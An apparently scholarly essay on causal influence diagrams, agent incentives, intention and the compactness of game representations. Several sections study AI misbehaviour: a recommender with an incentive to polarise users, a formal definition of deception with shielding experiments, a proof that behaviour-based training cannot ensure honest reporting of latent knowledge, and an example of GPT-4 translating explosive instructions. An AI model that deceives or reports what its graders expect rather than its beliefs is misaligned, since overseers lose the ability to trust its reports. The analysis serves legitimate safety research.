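*Agent Incentives* (2021) kept all four concepts but returned to the older names "value of information" and "value of control" for the first two. It also renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to stress that side effects don't count. If every optimal policy changes X but X doesn't affect the agent's utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X.

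### Two worlds with the same payoffs

Payoffs alone do not determine whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive. *Agent Incentives* shows this with two diagrams that differ in whether a variable X affects the agent's utility. In a simple version, a recommender chooses a neutral post (D = 0) or a polarising one (D = 1). In both diagrams, the user's opinion X copies D, and the system's utility U equals D. In the first, the user clicks because of their opinion (D → X → U). In the second, they click because of the post itself, and the opinion is a by-product (X ← D → U).

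1. Both worlds offer the same choices, and each choice leads to the same values of X and U.
2. A payoff table records only the choices and their payoffs. Here it has two entries, 0 for D = 0 and 1 for D = 1. The graphical game has one node with the same table, and the action-graph game has one node for each of the two actions, with the same payoffs.
3. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in the first world but not in the second. The best decision is D = 1 in both. If X took its value under D = 0, the utility would fall to 0 in the first world and stay at 1 in the second.
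4. So one cannot determine from any of these three representations whether the incentive exists.

Including X in an ordinary MAID doesn't solve the problem. The MAID's arrows need not be causal, so either graph validly describes either world.

One objection to the second premise is that a modeller could enlarge the table. If the modeller adds the option of showing the polarising post while holding the opinion at 0, the payoff for that option is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. A game tree can also represent the difference if it includes the branch on which D = 1 and X = 0, even though that branch has probability zero. But the modeller needs causal knowledge to fill in these payoffs, and must add an option to the table for every intervention of interest. The argument therefore shows only that the original table lacks the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

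The third premise may also seem to make the argument circular. The definition of an instrumental control incentive refers to interventions on X, so applying it requires causal information. The argument matters to a designer only if the two worlds differ in some other way.

### When the difference shows in behaviour

The system behaves identically in both worlds as long as nothing changes. To see the effect of a change, we add a penalty of 0.1 for choosing D = 1, so that the system is never indifferent. We also assume that it learns of each change before choosing its policy.

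| Change | If clicks depend on the opinion | If clicks depend on the post |
|---|---|---|
| None | Polarising post | Polarising post |
| The opinion is fixed, at either value | Neutral post | Polarising post |
| The opinion becomes the opposite of D | Neutral post | Polarising post |
| The system can also set the opinion to 1 directly, for 0.05 | Neutral post, and sets the opinion directly | Polarising post |

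In the first world, the system stops showing polarising posts if they no longer produce the opinion that leads to clicks. If another way of producing that opinion has a higher payoff (0.95 rather than 0.9), the system uses it instead. In the second world, neither change affects its choice. A designer who protects users' opinions from the system's influence would therefore end the polarising posts only in the first world.

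If the system cannot adapt to an intervention, its behaviour stays the same in both worlds, but its payoff may change. For example, if someone secretly sets the opinion to 0, the payoff of a system that shows polarising posts falls from 0.9 to −0.1 in the first world and stays at 0.9 in the second. Such an experiment shows which world we are in, just as allocating places by lottery would for the training course.

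The causal distinction is thus a prediction about adaptation. It has direct consequences for AI systems that developers retrain, redesign or move to new settings, but no practical use for a system that nobody will change and whose environment will stay the same.

Response incentives also depend on causal direction. In the training course example, the system's best policy is to hire applicants with good records whichever way the causation runs. If diligent people are more likely to complete the course, making an applicant less diligent can spoil their record and lose them the job, so there is a response incentive on diligence. If the course instead makes people diligent, changing their diligence afterwards affects neither the record nor the decision, so there is no such incentive.

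### What each concept requires of the model

The four concepts need different amounts of causal information.

| Concept | Graphical criterion for X | What the model must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path to the utilities that D affects, given D and the other observations | Conditional independences and the effects of the agent's own decision |
| Value of control | A directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction | Interventions on X |
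| Response incentive | A directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction | Counterfactuals |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from D through X to a utility | Counterfactuals |

Defining a response incentive requires counterfactuals because we have to compare the decisions an agent would make in the same circumstances under different values of X. A change in X might alter every individual decision without changing how often each option is chosen, and an experiment that measured only those frequencies would miss the effect.

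Interventions are often enough to assess instrumental control incentives. In the recommender example, a modeller can measure the effect of each post on opinions and of each combination of post and opinion on clicks, then combine them. This method fails if the post also affects a third variable, such as the user's mood, that influences both opinions and clicks. The nested counterfactual then refers to the same user's mood after two different posts, and no experiment can observe both.

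Everitt and colleagues argue in their post that inferring most types of incentive requires a causal model. The two worlds prove this for instrumental control incentives, and the training course proves it for response incentives. There is still no general result. The post cites an impossibility theorem by Miller and colleagues but leaves open which other incentives the theorem extends to.

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that all four criteria show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and that they require the modeller to know the causal relationships. The designer of an AI system often knows at least some of these relationships, because they follow from how the system and its objective work.

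### Incentives and intentions

An incentive is a property of the environment and the agent's objective, and an agent may fail to act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for its choice. Roughly, an agent that chose one action intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

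In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. The full definition also covers agents who act for several reasons, none of which would have been enough by itself.

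Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. The two can still differ in a particular case. Suppose a system chooses between two posts to maximize clicks. The first gets 10 clicks but annoys the user, which loses 2 of them, while the second gets 5 and annoys nobody. The system shows the first post and gets 8 clicks. It would have gotten 10 without the annoyance, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the user's annoyance. But it didn't intend to annoy the user, because the second post would be even worse if it were annoying too. An instrumental control incentive requires only that the decision's effect on a variable changes the agent's utility, so it includes effects that the agent would rather avoid.

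Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on how the world works. A recommender that wrongly believes strong opinions lead to clicks may intend to produce such opinions without having an incentive to do so.

Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test that fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. When the opinion is fixed at 1 in the two worlds, the system switches to the neutral post only if it had been showing the polarising one to change the opinion. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the agent chooses optimally after every possible intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

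They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. One agent trained on this version kept running to the end even when experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it. According to the test, it did not intend to get the coin, although the game rewarded it for doing so. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it.

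The test is less reliable with language models. Ward and colleagues describe a user who asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to translate instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. It is hard to fix one outcome in a language model's prompt without also giving the model other information.

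*Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark for language-model agents that addresses this problem by placing most of the incentives in the working environment, such as its documents, deadlines and logs, rather than in the prompt. Two of its variants permit the same action, but the action helps the agent complete its task in only one of them. If agents take the action more often in that variant, its usefulness is affecting their behaviour.

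## What carries over from one agent to several

The graphical criteria for response and control incentives come from *Agent Incentives*, which proves them for one agent making one decision. Hammond and colleagues leave extending them to several agents and several decisions to future work, and warn that this is "by no means trivial". In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues had already covered several decisions by a single agent, but only for value of information. They also leave multi-agent diagrams to future work.

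Applied safety research still uses the single-decision version. *MONA* (2025) analyses a training method that rewards an AI agent for each action's immediate result and for an overseer's approval of the action, but not for later results. The paper applies the criterion for instrumental control incentives to one action at a time. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has these incentives on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only on the next state and that step's rewards.

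### Holding the other agents' policies fixed

Some of the single-agent theory carries over directly. If a modeller fixes the policies of all agents but one, the other agents' decisions behave like chance variables, and all four criteria apply to the remaining agent if it has only one decision. The earlier analysis of the hiring system used this approach.

Fixing the other agents' policies adds no arrows to the graph, so the half of the control criterion that rules incentives out holds in every equilibrium. If no directed path leads from an agent's decision through X to its utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever the others do. In the job market example, the hiring system has no such incentive on education, because education comes before hiring.

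The other half, that a path can give rise to an incentive, is less certain to carry over. *Agent Incentives* proves it by letting every variable on the path copy the one before it. If one of those variables is another agent's decision, that agent may have no reason to copy anything.

### Information that hurts the agent who has it

Fixing policies also leaves out agents' reactions to a change, and these can make the value of information negative. Suppose agent 2 chooses whether to play. If it stays out, both agents get 0. If it plays, agent 1 either cooperates, which gives each agent 1, or bets on a fair coin. If agent 1 wins the bet, it gets 3 and agent 2 gets −3. If it loses, the payoffs are reversed.

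| What agent 1 sees | Agent 1's best choice if agent 2 plays | Agent 2's choice | Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cooperate | Play | 1, 1 |
| The coin, and agent 2 knows this | Bet and win | Stay out | 0, 0 |
| The coin, in secret | Bet and win | Play | 3, −3 |

Seeing the coin is worth 0 − 1 = −1 to agent 1 if agent 2 knows about it, and 3 − 1 = 2 if agent 2 doesn't. (These figures assume that agent 1 would make its best choice whenever agent 2 plays. Without that assumption there is another Nash equilibrium, in which an uninformed agent 1 threatens to bet and agent 2 stays out.)

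Less reliable information can do the same damage. If agent 1 sees a signal that is right with probability s, following it earns 3s − 3(1 − s) = 6s − 3 on average, which beats the payoff of 1 from cooperating when s is above two thirds. A signal that is right 60% of the time therefore changes nothing. If the signal is right 70% of the time, agent 1 gains 0.2 when agent 2 doesn't know about it, but loses its whole payoff of 1 when agent 2 does.

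In the MAID, the modeller adds the same arrow from the coin to agent 1's decision in both cases. The graphical test shows that the coin can have value, because it directly affects agent 1's utility, but not whether that value is 2 or −1. A designer who relied on the test might expect agent 1 to seek the information, when it would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to prove that it can't see the coin. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 1976 paper by Jean-Pierre Ponssard, give negative value of information as an example of why the extension to several agents is hard. The problem is not specific to graphs, and a modeller could also find the −1 by solving two game trees.

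### Which equilibria have the incentive

A game can have several equilibria, and an incentive may be present in all, some or none of them. In the job market, a directed path leads from the worker's education through the hiring decision to the worker's utility. We can check whether the worker has an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision by fixing the system's policy in each equilibrium.

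In the equilibria where nobody attends university, the system hires all non-graduates and would hire a graduate with probability q. A worker who did not attend but received a graduate's hiring outcome would get 5q instead of 5, so the incentive is present unless q = 1, when the system would hire everyone. In all the other equilibria, the system treats graduates better than non-graduates, so the incentive is present. The worker therefore has this incentive in almost every equilibrium.

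The hiring system's response incentive on temperament varies with the design of the game.

| Version of the job market | Equilibria with a response incentive on temperament |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| University costs 3.5 more | Some |
| A personality test reveals temperament to the system | All |

In the original version, if everyone or nobody attends university, changing a person's temperament doesn't change their education, so the system has no incentive to respond to temperament. As we saw, it also has none in the equilibrium where half of the hard-working people attend. When university costs 3.5 more, the system has the incentive in an equilibrium with perfect sorting, but not in another where nobody attends and it hires everyone. With the personality test, every best policy hires hard-working applicants and rejects lazy ones, so the system's decision always depends on temperament.

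All three graphs admit the incentive, so the criterion can't distinguish these cases. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an incentive occurs in at least one rational outcome or in all of them. Which question to ask depends on the designer's purpose. To exclude a dangerous incentive, a designer has to show that it occurs in no equilibrium. If the system ought to respond to something, such as a shutdown button, the designer wants the incentive to respond to be present in every equilibrium.

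Averaging over equilibria is another option, but it can hide a lot. In Hammond and colleagues' insurance model, savvy customers are sometimes indifferent between staying and switching. Before the ban on price discrimination, the share of customers who switch is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on what the indifferent ones do. After the ban, it is 0% or 43.2%. With equal weight on each outcome, the average falls from 36% to 21.6%. Yet a comparison of individual outcomes could show anything from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2. (The earlier doubts about the prices after the ban apply to these figures too.)

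### Signalling, manipulation and other reasoning patterns

One result for several agents is older than causal games. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, studied when an agent in a MAID cares about its decision, meaning that its expected payoff depends on which action it takes. They identified four patterns of paths that can give agent A a reason to care:

- **Direct effect:** A's action affects A's payoff without passing through anyone else's decision.
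- **Manipulation:** A's action changes what is best for agent B, and B's resulting choice affects A.
- **Signalling:** A knows something that matters to B, and B can infer it from A's action.
- **Revealing or denying:** A's action determines how much B can learn about something else.

Pfeffer and Gal prove that the four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision, assuming that agents treat two observations differently only if the difference matters to them. They also prove that whenever one of the patterns is present, some probabilities and payoffs make the agent care. These results resemble soundness and completeness, but they concern whether a decision matters to an agent, not which variables the agent has reason to control.

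In the job market, the worker's choice has a direct effect, because university is costly, and it can also signal temperament. The choice isn't manipulation in this sense, because education affects the firm's payoff only through the hiring decision.

A card game in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) shows why a path through another agent's decision may not be enough to create an incentive. Agent A sees a card that is High, Medium or Low and tells agent B which it is, truthfully or not. B wins $10 for guessing the card correctly. A gets $10 if B guesses High, $5 if B guesses Medium and $2 if B guesses Low, whatever the card is.

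If these are the only players, the graph has a directed path from A's message through B's guess to A's payoff, so it meets the single-agent criterion for a control incentive. But A's payoff doesn't depend on the card, so A has no reason to let the message depend on it. The message then carries no information about the card, so B has no reason to use it. Under Pfeffer and Gal's assumption, A has no control incentive on B's guess, whatever numbers the modeller assigns to this graph.

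Nash equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this. If the cards are equally likely, there is also an equilibrium in which A always says "High" and B guesses whatever A says. B is right a third of the time, which is the best B can do without information. A now has a control incentive on B's guess.

Antos and Pfeffer's full version adds a third player, C, who sees the card and wins $10 for predicting B's guess. B sees C's prediction before guessing. Their algorithm replaces A's decision with a random one and deletes arrows that no longer matter. This gives the modeller two game trees with nine leaves each instead of one with 27. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

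As with Milch and Koller's reductions, every equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original, but the original can have equilibria that the simplified game lacks. Suppose A and C both name the true card, and B guesses that card if they agree and Low if they don't. None of the three can gain by deviating, and B always wins. The simplified game has no such equilibrium, because in it B guesses without information.

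Antos and Pfeffer also applied the algorithm to a principal who makes pay offers to an agent in two rounds. The principal can't see whether the agent is good or bad, but first-round effort affects the agent's reputation. The algorithm found a manipulation pattern in which a bad agent may work hard at first to get a better second offer. It also found a reason for the principal to start with a moderate offer, since a very high one might make both types work hard and so hide which type the agent is. Antos and Pfeffer supplied these interpretations themselves. The algorithm finds only the paths and does not measure how much each pattern matters.

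The patterns depend on information edges and on the paths between variables. A payoff table for whole policies has no nodes for the card or the message, so a modeller could use it to find the equilibria but not the patterns. A game tree can represent some forms of manipulation, however. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player who judges each move by the worst outcome that still seems possible, and a second player who can reveal information that rules outcomes out. In one example, the second player reveals information that makes the cautious player move left instead of right, which raises the second player's payoff from 2 to 3. The advantage of the MAID is that the modeller can look for such patterns before knowing the payoffs.

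### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn the person's preferences from their actions. Hammond and colleagues model this as a MAID in which both act at each step, their actions change a shared state, and only the person observes the reward.

The analysis treats everything up to the person's second action as having already happened, which leaves the robot a single decision to which the incentive criteria can be applied. A path leads from the person's preferences through their second action to the robot's decision, so the graph admits a response incentive on the preferences. Another path leads from the robot's decision through the next state to the reward, so the graph also admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. A designer would want both incentives in a helpful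 robot.

Whether the robot has the response incentive depends on the person's policy. Suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and presses a left or right button before the robot serves a drink. Both get 1 if the robot serves the drink the person wants and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the person presses left for tea and right for coffee, the robot serves the drink indicated, and both get 1. In another, the person always presses left and the robot always serves tea, so both get one half on average. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, and here the robot has no response incentive on the person's preferences. The reduction to a single decision leaves out how the two reach the better equilibrium.

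A payoff table for whole policies would show both equilibria and their payoffs. But the preferences would appear only in the averaged payoffs, so a modeller could not use the table alone to say that the robot responds to those preferences.

### Deception and intention

Researchers have also used structural causal games to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

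1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

Belief is defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Intention means roughly what it did in the example of Bob's garage. An agent intends an outcome if it would no longer need its policy were that outcome guaranteed.

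In their first example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows which, and either defends or retreats. An attacker sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats.

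A weak defender deceives the attacker in this equilibrium. The attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. So it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The weak defender defends in order to prevent the attack, because if the attacker were certain to hold back anyway, the defender would prefer to retreat and get 3 instead of 2. Against this attacker, the deceptive defender averages 2.9, while an honest defender, who retreats when weak, would average 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 1 = 2.8.

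The definition uses information edges because it depends on which agents can see the defender's strength. It also requires interventions that show an agent something new or fix another agent's decision, and a prediction of how the agent would adapt. A table of policies and payoffs would give the same equilibrium, but it contains no variable that the attacker could have a false belief about.

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways to prevent deception. The first removes the arrow from the defender's decision to the attacker's decision during training, so the defender has no reason to mislead and learns the honest policy. But this also removes any reason to influence others helpfully. In a second game, an informant knows a number and earns a reward only by affecting another player's bet on it. With the corresponding arrow removed, the informant doesn't learn a useful policy.

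The second method, shielding, checks each new policy for deception in every possible situation and accepts only policies that pass. It found the best honest policy in both games. However, both games last a single step, and the experiments kept the target's policy fixed. Checking every situation could also become intractable in larger games.

Intention is hard to define. Hammond and colleagues adapt a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner to structural causal games. It requires an intended outcome to be the best of those the action could bring about. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender that earns reward for watch time. The recommender gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the older definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only in that case.

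Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can influence. The recommender therefore intends the user to watch when its choice of content determines whether the user watches. Their formal treatment covers one agent with one decision and leaves several decisions to future work. It needs a causal model because it compares what the agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed with what it would do otherwise, and a list of actions and payoffs is not enough to make that comparison.

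### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may know things that its developers cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study whether training can make such a system report its beliefs honestly. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

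Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather and grade its answers about wind with an instrument that works throughout training. An honest system reports whether it believes there is wind. Another system reports what it predicts the instrument will show. Both give the same answers in training, so they earn the same reward. If the instrument later jams at "no wind" on a windy day, a well-informed honest system says it is windy, while the other says it isn't.

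Selecting for capability doesn't solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if, after every change in its environment, it chooses a policy that is optimal under the training objective. A system that predicts the developers' evaluation meets this standard because it still earns the highest reward after the instrument jams. The theorem does not cover training strategies that also use information about a system's internals.

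In the proof setting, arrows into the system's decision show what it observes, and variables that the developers can't observe have no arrow into the training objective. Interventions represent changes in the environment, and the agent is a rule that assigns a policy to each change. A payoff table could show that the two systems earn the same reward, but not which of them reports its beliefs about the wind.

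The problem involves both developers and an AI system, but the diagram has only one agent. The developers appear through the objective they choose and the variables that objective can depend on, so the model leaves out a developer who changes the questions or the grading in response to the system's policy.

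## Payoff locality and the cost of scale

The job market has two agents, so a computer can store it in any of the formats. With a hundred agents, the format can determine whether a computer can store the game. Graphical games and action-graph games stay small by exploiting payoff locality, which means that an agent's payoff depends on only a few other agents, or only on how many agents chose each of a few actions.

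### Few neighbours: graphical games

Suppose 100 players have two actions each, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and those of three others. A payoff table for the whole game holds 100 · 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 1.3 × 10³². A graphical game gives each player a table for their own neighbourhood, with 2⁴ = 16 entries, so it needs only 1,600 numbers.

Locality can also make a game easier to solve. Kearns and colleagues give an algorithm for games whose graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops.

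1. Choose any player as the root. Working inwards from the outermost players, build a table for each player and the next one towards the root. The table marks every pair of strategies that is compatible with an equilibrium among the players further out.
2. A player in the middle combines the tables of its outer neighbours. The algorithm marks a strategy only if it is a best response to some combination of neighbours' strategies that those tables allow, and it records the combination.
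3. At the root, pick any strategy that survives. Then work outwards and read everyone else's strategy from the records.

Because players can randomise, a complete table would have infinitely many entries. Kearns and colleagues therefore round every probability to a multiple of a small number τ. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and nobody has more than three neighbours, their bound implies that rounding changes a player's payoff by at most 256τ. A player can then gain at most 512τ by deviating from a rounded equilibrium. To guarantee that this gain is below 0.1, we must divide the range from 0 to 1 into more than 5,000 steps.

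The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Still, Blum and colleagues object that such methods need crude approximations to finish in reasonable time, and that an approximate equilibrium may not be near any exact one. Their own method finds exact equilibria in graphs of any shape. It starts with an altered version of the game that has an obvious solution, then follows that solution while gradually undoing the alteration. In their tests, it took about as long as the approximate methods, and often less time.

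### Few counts: action-graph games

Suppose 100 AI agents choose among five servers, and each agent's payoff depends only on the number of agents on its server. Any two agents affect each other if they choose the same server, so the graphical game has an edge between every pair. It needs 100 · 5¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 8 × 10⁷¹, as many as the full table.

The action-graph game has five nodes, one per server, each with an arrow to itself. It stores one payoff for each load from 1 to 100 on each server, or 500 numbers in total. It is this small because an agent's payoff depends on how many agents chose its server, but not on which agents they are (anonymity) or on the loads on the other servers (context-specific independence).

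Jiang and colleagues prove a general bound. With n agents, |A| actions and at most I arrows into any action, an action-graph game stores at most

|A| · (n − 1 + I)! / ((n − 1)! · I!)

payoffs. The fraction counts the ways to distribute the other n − 1 agents among I neighbouring actions and "elsewhere". In the server game, I = 1 and the bound is 5 · 100 = 500. If the load on one other server also mattered, I would be 2 and the bound 25,250. For a fixed I, the bound grows no faster than nᴵ. An action-graph game never stores more payoffs than the full table, and it can represent any graphical game without becoming larger.

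Sometimes a player's payoff depends on many actions, but only through a few totals. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, players decide whether and where to open a coffee shop in a city. A shop's profit depends on how many competitors are in the same block, in the surrounding blocks and elsewhere. By adding nodes for these totals, the modeller can describe a game with 80 players and 25 blocks using about 2.2 million numbers, whereas the full payoff table would need more than 10¹¹⁵.

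### Computing expected payoffs

An agent choosing a server needs to know how likely each load is. Summing over every combination of the other 99 agents' choices would take 5⁹⁹ terms, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁹. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by adding the agents one at a time and keeping only the probability of each count.

Suppose there are just three other agents, which choose server A with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

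| Agents added so far | None on A | One on A | Two on A | Three on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| First two | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Each entry is computed from the row above. For example, after two agents are added, exactly one is on A if the first chose it and the second did not (0.5 · 0.8) or the reverse (0.5 · 0.2). If an agent's payoff is 1 divided by the load, its expected payoff from choosing A is 0.36 + 0.49/2 + 0.14/3 + 0.01/4, or about 0.65. With 99 other agents, the same procedure takes 9,900 multiplications.

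In general, computing an expected payoff takes time polynomial in the size of the action-graph game. The time is also polynomial in the number of agents if the number of arrows into each action stays below a fixed limit. This helps a great deal in practice because algorithms that search for equilibria compute expected payoffs repeatedly.

Jiang and colleagues ran existing equilibrium algorithms with payoff tables and with action graphs. Both versions find the same equilibrium from the same starting point, so any difference in speed comes from the representation. In one test game, players choose a field of study and a level of education and compete with people who have similar qualifications. With six players, the action-graph version was about 100 times faster. With more than six, the table version ran out of memory on machines with 2 GB, while the action-graph version solved 16-player games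 in an average of 24 minutes. With a different algorithm, action graphs were about 30 times faster than tables on four-player coffee-shop games. For very small games, computing expected payoffs from a table was quicker because it involves less bookkeeping.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium of an action-graph game is PPAD-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2008) proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when the action graph is a tree or when all agents are alike. However, many particular games are easy to solve. The server game, for example, is a congestion game, in which agents share resources and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Such games always have an equilibrium without randomisation, and agents reach one if they keep switching, one at a time,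 to a better option. In the server game, with payoffs of 1 divided by the load, they stop when each server has 20 agents.

### The server game as a MAID

A direct MAID of the server game has 100 decisions and 100 utility variables. Each agent's utility depends on its own choice and potentially on everyone else's, so every utility variable has 100 parents and a table with 5¹⁰⁰ entries. The MAID is therefore as large as the full payoff table. Its arrows show that one agent can affect another, but not that only the number of agents matters or that agents on different servers do not affect each other.

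Jiang and colleagues describe a remedy in their paper on temporal action-graph games. For each server, the modeller adds a chain of counting variables. The first records whether agent 1 chose the server, the next adds agent 2's choice, and so on until the last gives the total load. Each variable has at most two parents, the previous count and one agent's decision. Specifying all five chains takes 126,250 numbers.

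The modeller then splits each agent's utility into five utility variables, one per server. Each variable depends on the agent's choice and that server's load, and is zero if the agent chose a different server. Each has 5 · 101 = 505 entries, so the utilities take 252,500 numbers. This brings the whole MAID to 378,750 numbers, which is far more than 500 but easily fits in a computer's memory.

Another option is to keep one utility variable per agent and store its values as a tree instead of a table. If the variable's parents are the agent's choice and the five loads, a full table would have 5 · 101⁵ entries, or about 53 billion. A tree that branches first on the agent's choice, and then only on the chosen server's load, has 505 leaves. Jiang and colleagues caution that more compact ways of storing payoffs, including decision trees, do not always make a game faster to solve.

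The tree also contains information that the graph lacks. Once the agent has chosen a server, four of the five loads are irrelevant to its utility, but the graph still has arrows from all five, so the graphical criteria cannot account for this. For an agent whose only optimal choice is server A, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the load of server B, although changing that load would not affect the agent's payoff.

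### Where a MAID saves space

MAIDs exploit a different type of structure, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. In Koller and Milch's road example, each landowner's private information has three possible values and each landowner has three options for what to build, so the game tree for 34 landowners has about 2.8 × 10³² leaves.

If a landowner's payoff in the MAID depends on their private information, their own building, and the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road, each utility table has 3⁵ = 243 entries. Specifying the probabilities of the private information takes two more numbers. The MAID therefore needs at most 245 numbers per landowner, or 8,330 for all 34.

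Blum and colleagues use a simpler version of the story, a graphical game in which all landowners build at once and have no private information. Each payoff table then has at most 3⁴ = 81 entries, so 34 landowners need at most 2,754 numbers, compared with about 5.7 × 10¹⁷ for the full table. But this version leaves out what each landowner knows and sees.

The MAID also makes the original game easier to solve, because Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance shows which decision rules the modeller can work out first. In the road example, a landowner needs to predict the neighbour across the road, who builds at the same time, and the neighbours to the south, who build later. The modeller can therefore start with the southernmost pair and work north, solving 17 two-player games instead of one 34-player game. Each two-player game has 3⁶ = 729 combinations of two buildings to the north,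 two pieces of private information and two choices.

The decomposition does not help with the server game, because all 100 agents choose at the same time and each needs to predict the others, so their decision rules form a single group.

### When a game tree is smaller

Hammond and colleagues concede that game trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better, where earlier moves determine the later options. Suppose two negotiators take turns to accept the current offer or continue, until one accepts or they have made ten moves. The tree has 11 leaves and needs 22 payoffs. In a naive MAID, all ten decisions are parents of both utilities, so each utility table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. Most of them describe impossible histories, such as accepting on the second move and continuing on the fifth.

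The modeller can fix this by adding a variable that records when the negotiation ended. This variable has 11 possible values, so each utility needs only 11 entries. But the modeller has to find the right variable, whereas the tree leaves out the impossible histories automatically.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that temporal action-graph games can be more compact than MAIDs when payoffs depend on counts, or when the chosen action determines which variables matter. In their view, every model has weaknesses, and its usefulness depends on its strengths.

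### Incentives without solving the game

A defender of causal games can reply that incentive analysis often doesn't need the payoff tables. To check whether an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on the load of server A, one looks for a directed path from the agent's decision through that load to its utility. A standard search examines each arrow at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. The MAID with counting variables has 1,995 arrows, and even the direct MAID, whose tables no computer could store, has only 10,000.

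The d-separation test for value of information also takes linear time. Finding a minimal reduction requires repeating the test as arrows are removed, which takes longer but is still practical.

This is a good reply if the designer wants to rule out an incentive, because a missing path rules it out in every equilibrium, so the hardness of finding equilibria does not matter. Finding equilibria faster with an action-graph game would not settle the question, because payoffs alone do not determine control incentives.

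The reply is weaker if a path exists and the designer wants to know how much it matters. Suppose again that an agent on a server with load k gets 1/k. If the load were what it would have been without that agent, the agent would get 1/(k − 1). The difference is 0.5 when two agents share a server, but less than 0.003 when 20 do. Both cases have an instrumental control incentive and the same kind of path in the graph.

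The value of seeing the loads also depends on the equilibrium. In an example with four agents and two servers, one agent secretly sees the others' choices before making its own.

| Equilibrium | Payoff without seeing | Payoff with seeing | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents always choose each server | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every agent tosses a fair coin | 0.469 | 0.625 | 0.156 |

In the first equilibrium, the agent already knows where the others will be, so it learns nothing new from seeing the loads. In the second, one of the servers is empty with probability ¼, and otherwise the less crowded server has one agent. An agent that can see the loads therefore averages ¼ · 1 + ¾ · ½ = 0.625. The graph admits value of information in both equilibria, but it doesn't determine this average or how likely each equilibrium is.

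Finding the figure requires computing expected payoffs, which the action-graph algorithm does well. No format determines which equilibrium will occur. With 100 agents and five servers, there are about 10⁶⁶ equilibria without randomisation, all with the same loads, which differ only in which agents use which server. The shared loads make them easier to handle in an action-graph game, and a designer who cares only about loads can treat them as one outcome.

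### Combining counts with information

A modeller can represent information and exploit anonymity in the same model. Suppose 100 workers each know only their own temperament and decide whether to go to university. The hiring system then fills 20 jobs by drawing lots among the graduates. Each worker's payoff depends on their temperament, their education and the number of graduates.

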